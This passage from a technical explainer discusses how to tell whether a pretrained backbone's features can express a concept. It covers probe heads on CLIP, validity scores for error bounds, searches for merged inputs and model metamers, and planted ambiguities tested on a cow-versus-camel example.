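|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR (coloured shapes) | 56% | 96% | 12% |
| PUG:SPAR (animals) | 51% | 99% | 25% |
| PUG:SPARE (animals, positions randomised) | 50% | 95% | 12% |

CLIP did little better than chance, even though the information was there in a form that a linear head could use. The problem was how CLIP compares image and caption vectors. A linear transformation of the caption vectors improved the matching without changing the encoders, the networks that produce the vectors.

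Two precautions make this result convincing. No combination of object and attribute appeared in both the training and the test images, so the heads couldn't succeed by memorising combinations. The researchers also built PUG:SPARE themselves, because an object's position in PUG:SPAR revealed its attribute.

As a control, they also trained encoders to recognise which colours were present but not to link them to objects. Linear heads still scored 66% on the image vectors and 85% on the text vectors. Guessing one of eight colours gives 12%, but a head that detects both colours in a scene and picks one at random for the cube is right about half the time. Even this higher baseline leaves much of the 85% unexplained, so a good score is weak evidence that the features contain the concept unless the user knows what features without it would score.

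When no head succeeds, the user still has to find the cause. *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (2023) divides the error of a head on pretrained features into four parts by adding one limitation at a time, such as a restricted architecture or a small number of labels. A user can instead remove limitations one at a time until a head succeeds.

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
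| A linear head fails, but a richer head on the same features succeeds | The head class |
| Every head on the features fails, but a network trained on the raw inputs succeeds | The backbone |
| Even a network trained on the raw inputs fails | The inputs, the labels or the network's design |
| A head fits its training examples but fails on new ones | Too few labelled examples |

The first two rows can be hard to tell apart. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) found that linear heads could easily detect whether an object was present, but were worse at counting objects and did poorly on their orientation and relative positions. Later parts of the system could still infer some of this spatial information, so the features contained it in a less accessible form.

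For linear heads, a linear program can determine exactly whether any linear rule fits a given set of examples. In Example B, no linear rule fits them once the user adds the missing point (1,1). If there are few examples, finding a rule that fits is only weak evidence that a linear head can express the concept. With 512 features, a linear head can usually fit any labelling of up to 513 examples, so the test needs many more examples than features or a separate test set.

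Occasionally the design of a backbone settles the question without any data. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (2026) considers a system like CLIP whose caption encoder simply adds up a vector for each word. The right caption $c$ and the swapped caption $c'$ contain the same words, so they get the same vector $t$. For an image vector $i$, the right caption's advantage is

$$\langle i,\; t(c) - t(c')\rangle = \langle i, 0\rangle = 0.$$

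Training the word vectors or the image encoder cannot change this. CLIP's real caption encoder is not of this kind, which is confirmed by the fact that linear heads succeed on its text vectors.

### Does a larger class break the agreement?

A user without labelled mismatched cases can enlarge the hypothesis class, for example by using richer heads, unfreezing the backbone or switching to a different one, and then train diverse heads again. A concept that the old class could not express may then show up as disagreement between the new heads.

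However, the new rules have to be of the right kind. In *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, Li, Koh and Du (2024) tested models on pairs of photographs that differ only in a detail such as whether a mug is to the left or right of a plate. They kept CLIP's image encoder frozen and varied what read its output. The encoder outputs one summary vector for the whole image and 576 vectors for small patches of it. CLIP uses only the summary vector, while LLaVA, which connects the encoder to a language model, uses the patch vectors.

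| What reads the encoder's output | Single photographs right | Both in a pair right |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP's matching, summary vector | 49.0% | 1.9% |
| The same, after more training that included captions with left and right swapped | 50.5% | 1.0% |
| LLaVA, retrained on the summary vector | 44.2% | 8.7% |
| LLaVA, retrained on the patch vectors | 84.5% | 68.9% |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% |

The first row implies that CLIP chose the same caption for both photographs in about 94% of pairs. More data didn't help, and neither did a far more powerful reader of the same vector. Reading the patches did help, so the encoder had represented left and right, but its summary vector didn't carry the distinction in a usable form. A user should therefore check which of a backbone's outputs the heads receive before concluding that the backbone has lost a concept.

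New disagreement is worth investigating. If the heads still fit the source labels, it proves that the larger class contains another rule that fits them, but that rule may not be the intended one. Suppose a new backbone's features encode both the background and the type of camera, and in the source data one camera took all the cow photographs while another took all the camels. One diverse head would then use the background and another the camera, and neither would recognise the animal. If the class is large enough to contain every possible labelling, disagreement is certain and therefore uninformative.

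Labeling a few of the newly disputed examples can show whether the old heads were wrong on them. If the labels contradict the old heads, those heads were making unanimous errors that the first round of training could not reveal. If the labels support the old heads, they count against only one rival. Continued agreement among heads in the larger class is also limited evidence, because the change may have left out the missing property again or the search may have failed to find a head that disagrees.

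### A warning from the critic's training

Rosenfeld and Garg found a possible warning sign in the training of their critic, the classifier that looks for disagreement on target data. With the full set of features, the critic's agreement with the original classifier on source data rose quickly to a maximum. When they removed most of the dimensions, it rose slowly and unevenly. This change appeared at around the number of dimensions where the error bound became too low. Checking for this sign requires no target labels.

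They turned this pattern into a *validity score*. Let $a_i$ be the critic's agreement with the classifier on source data after the $i$-th pass through the training data, and let $m$ be the pass with the highest agreement. The score is

$$\frac{a_m}{a_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{m}|a_i - a_{i-1}|}.$$

If agreement rises from 70% to 90% and then to 98%, the score is $0.98/(0.70+0.20+0.08) = 1$. If it moves from 60% to 80%, 65%, 85%, 75% and then 90%, the changes add up to 80 points. Adding the initial 60 points gives a score of $0.90/1.40$, or about 0.64. Reversals lower the score, but a slow, steady rise still scores 1.

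Across Rosenfeld and Garg's datasets, the score correlated roughly with how far the error bound lay above the true error. A user who discarded bounds with low scores could remove more dimensions and get tighter estimates, but those estimates would be moderately less reliable. Rosenfeld and Garg describe the formula as the first they tried and expect that others could greatly improve it.

A low score is a reason to suspect that the critic's class is too small, but a high score is much less informative about whether one concept is missing. The experiments removed many dimensions at once. A backbone that lacks only the difference between cows and camels may still give a critic plenty of other properties to learn from quickly, which would keep the score high. A critic also scores 1 whenever its agreement is already at its maximum after the first pass, even if its features are too poor to ever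 expose the classifier's errors.

### Searching for merged inputs

A user can also look directly for pairs of inputs that a person would label differently but that produce the same activations at some layer of a network. A backbone creates such pairs when it discards a concept. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) calls them *invariance-based adversarial examples*.

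To construct such images, Jacobsen and colleagues built image classifiers whose computations can run backwards. The final layer of such a network has one part that determines the label and another that doesn't affect it. They combined the first part from one image with the second part from another and ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet categories as the first. They also found images of this kind for an ordinary network, using a search by gradual adjustment.

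They also trained a network to tell which of two spheres, one inside the other, a point lay on. It was 100% accurate, yet they could move points from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing its answer. High accuracy on familiar data therefore didn't rule out collisions. But a new classifier that read the ignored part of the final layer did not have this weakness. For diverse heads, the search therefore has to find inputs that match in the shared features the heads receive. If only the final outputs match, one head ignores the difference between the inputs, but another head might still use it.

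*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) describes a search that works at any layer. It adjusts random noise until the network's activations at the chosen layer match those for a natural image. Feather and colleagues accepted the result, a *model metamer*, only if its activations matched far more closely than those of random image pairs and the network gave it the same label as the natural image. In a feedforward network, later layers cannot recover a difference that an earlier layer has removed, so the search can help to find the layer where the difference is lost.

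People then tried to sort the metamers into 16 categories. For all ten image networks in the main experiments, people did worse on metamers from later layers and were close to guessing on those from the last layers, many of which looked like noise. This is strong evidence that the networks ignore things that matter to people, but weaker evidence about a particular classifier's errors, because expressibility depends only on the source and target data. A backbone that confuses a camel with noise may still separate every real camel from every real cow.

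People have to check the labels of constructed images. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), researchers altered 100 handwritten digits to try to change what people saw. At least 70% of people agreed on a new label for 55 of the images and kept the original label for 34. When the label did change, networks trained to resist small, harmless changes agreed with people less often than networks without that training. Such training can evidently teach a network to ignore changes that matter.

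Searching among real images avoids some of these problems. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) compares CLIP with DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions. It collects pairs of photographs whose vectors have a similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, where 1 means the same direction. The researchers wrote questions about the differences they saw, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% of the 300 questions correctly, while most of the AI systems tested scored below chance on pairs.

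A search like this needs no labels until people inspect the pairs at the end. Its main weakness is that it finds only differences that the second encoder represents. A larger encoder of the same type may not help much. Among CLIP-type models with about 430 million to 5 billion parameters, greater size and more training data helped with only two of nine kinds of visual detail.

A pair can also have high similarity without being a collision. On a caption-matching version of the questions, Li and colleagues found that CLIP got 20.7% of pairs right, compared with 49.6% for LLaVA, which used the same frozen image encoder. The encoder had therefore kept some differences that barely showed in its summary vectors. A user who finds a close pair should run an expressibility test on the difference between its two images.

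Replacing the backbone can separate the pairs, but this doesn't prove that the new one has no collisions. *un²CLIP* (2025) reports that a retrained version of CLIP did better on pairs from this benchmark. Those pairs were selected because the original CLIP failed to separate them, so a fair test of the new encoder would need a new search. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) generates images that match the activations of several models at once, and people recognise these more easily than images matched to a single model. This suggests that much of what one model ignores is specific to that model, so a different backbone might detect it.

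For some backbones, exact collisions are practically impossible. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that if a standard language model starts with random weights, then with probability 1 it gives different internal states to any two different prompts, even after training. They found no collisions in billions of comparisons across six models. If the prompt determines the intended label, the final state does too, so no such model can fail in exactly the way Example A does. A linear head may still be unable to compute the label from that state, and two states can be so close that no practical head separates them. For language models, a merged-input search should therefore look for states that are nearly the same.

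### Planting an ambiguity

A user can also test the procedure on a problem with a known answer. They could, for example, paste a small square onto every photograph. In the source data the square would be red for cows and blue for camels, and in the target data its colour would be random. The colour of the square is then a second concept that fits every source label, and the heads ought to find it. If they still agree on the target data, their agreement on the original photographs is no evidence that only one concept fits the source labels.

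Lee and colleagues' toy problem and perfectly matched image datasets work in much the same way, because the researchers knew the competing concepts in advance.

A user can also plant ambiguities to measure how often the search fails. Suppose they plant 20, train heads directly to confirm that both concepts are expressible in every case, and find that DivDis separates the two concepts in 14. The search has then missed 30% of the ambiguities it could have found. This estimate applies to the real problem only if the planted concepts are about as hard to learn as the real ones, and a coloured square is probably much easier to learn than the shape of an animal.

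Passing this test shows that the features and heads can express the planted pair and that training can separate the two. It doesn't show the same for any other concept. For example, a backbone that keeps the colours of squares and backgrounds but loses the information about the animal would still pass.

### Example A under each check

In Example A, the backbone keeps only the background $u$ and drops the animal $w$, so every head gets the same 200 of the 400 target photographs wrong. The checks give the following results.

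| Check | Result in Example A |
|---|---|
| Random audit | Ten labels expose at least one error with a probability above 99.9% |
| Expressibility test | On photographs with all four combinations equally common, no head, linear or deep, gets more than half right |
| Richer heads | The heads still agree, because every head that fits the source data must output $u$ |
| A new backbone that keeps $u$ and $w$ | Diverse heads can disagree on 200 photographs, and one label from these picks out the head for $w$ |
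| Validity score | 1 if the critic matches the classifier on all source data after the first pass, so possibly no warning |
| Merged-input search | A cow on grass and a camel on grass have the same features, so the backbone cannot express the concept |
| Planted coloured square | The heads still agree, because the backbone drops the colour of the square too, and the user has a warning |

The user can check whether the photographs lack the concept by training a whole network on them with the intended labels. The animals are visible, so the network should succeed, which would leave the backbone as the reason no head can express the concept.

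The audit is easy here because half the photographs are mismatched. If only 4 of the 400 were mismatched, a random sample of ten to label would include one about 10% of the time. The expressibility test would still work, because the user supplies the mismatched cases deliberately. A merged-input search over all 400 photographs would also work if the second encoder can distinguish cows from camels.
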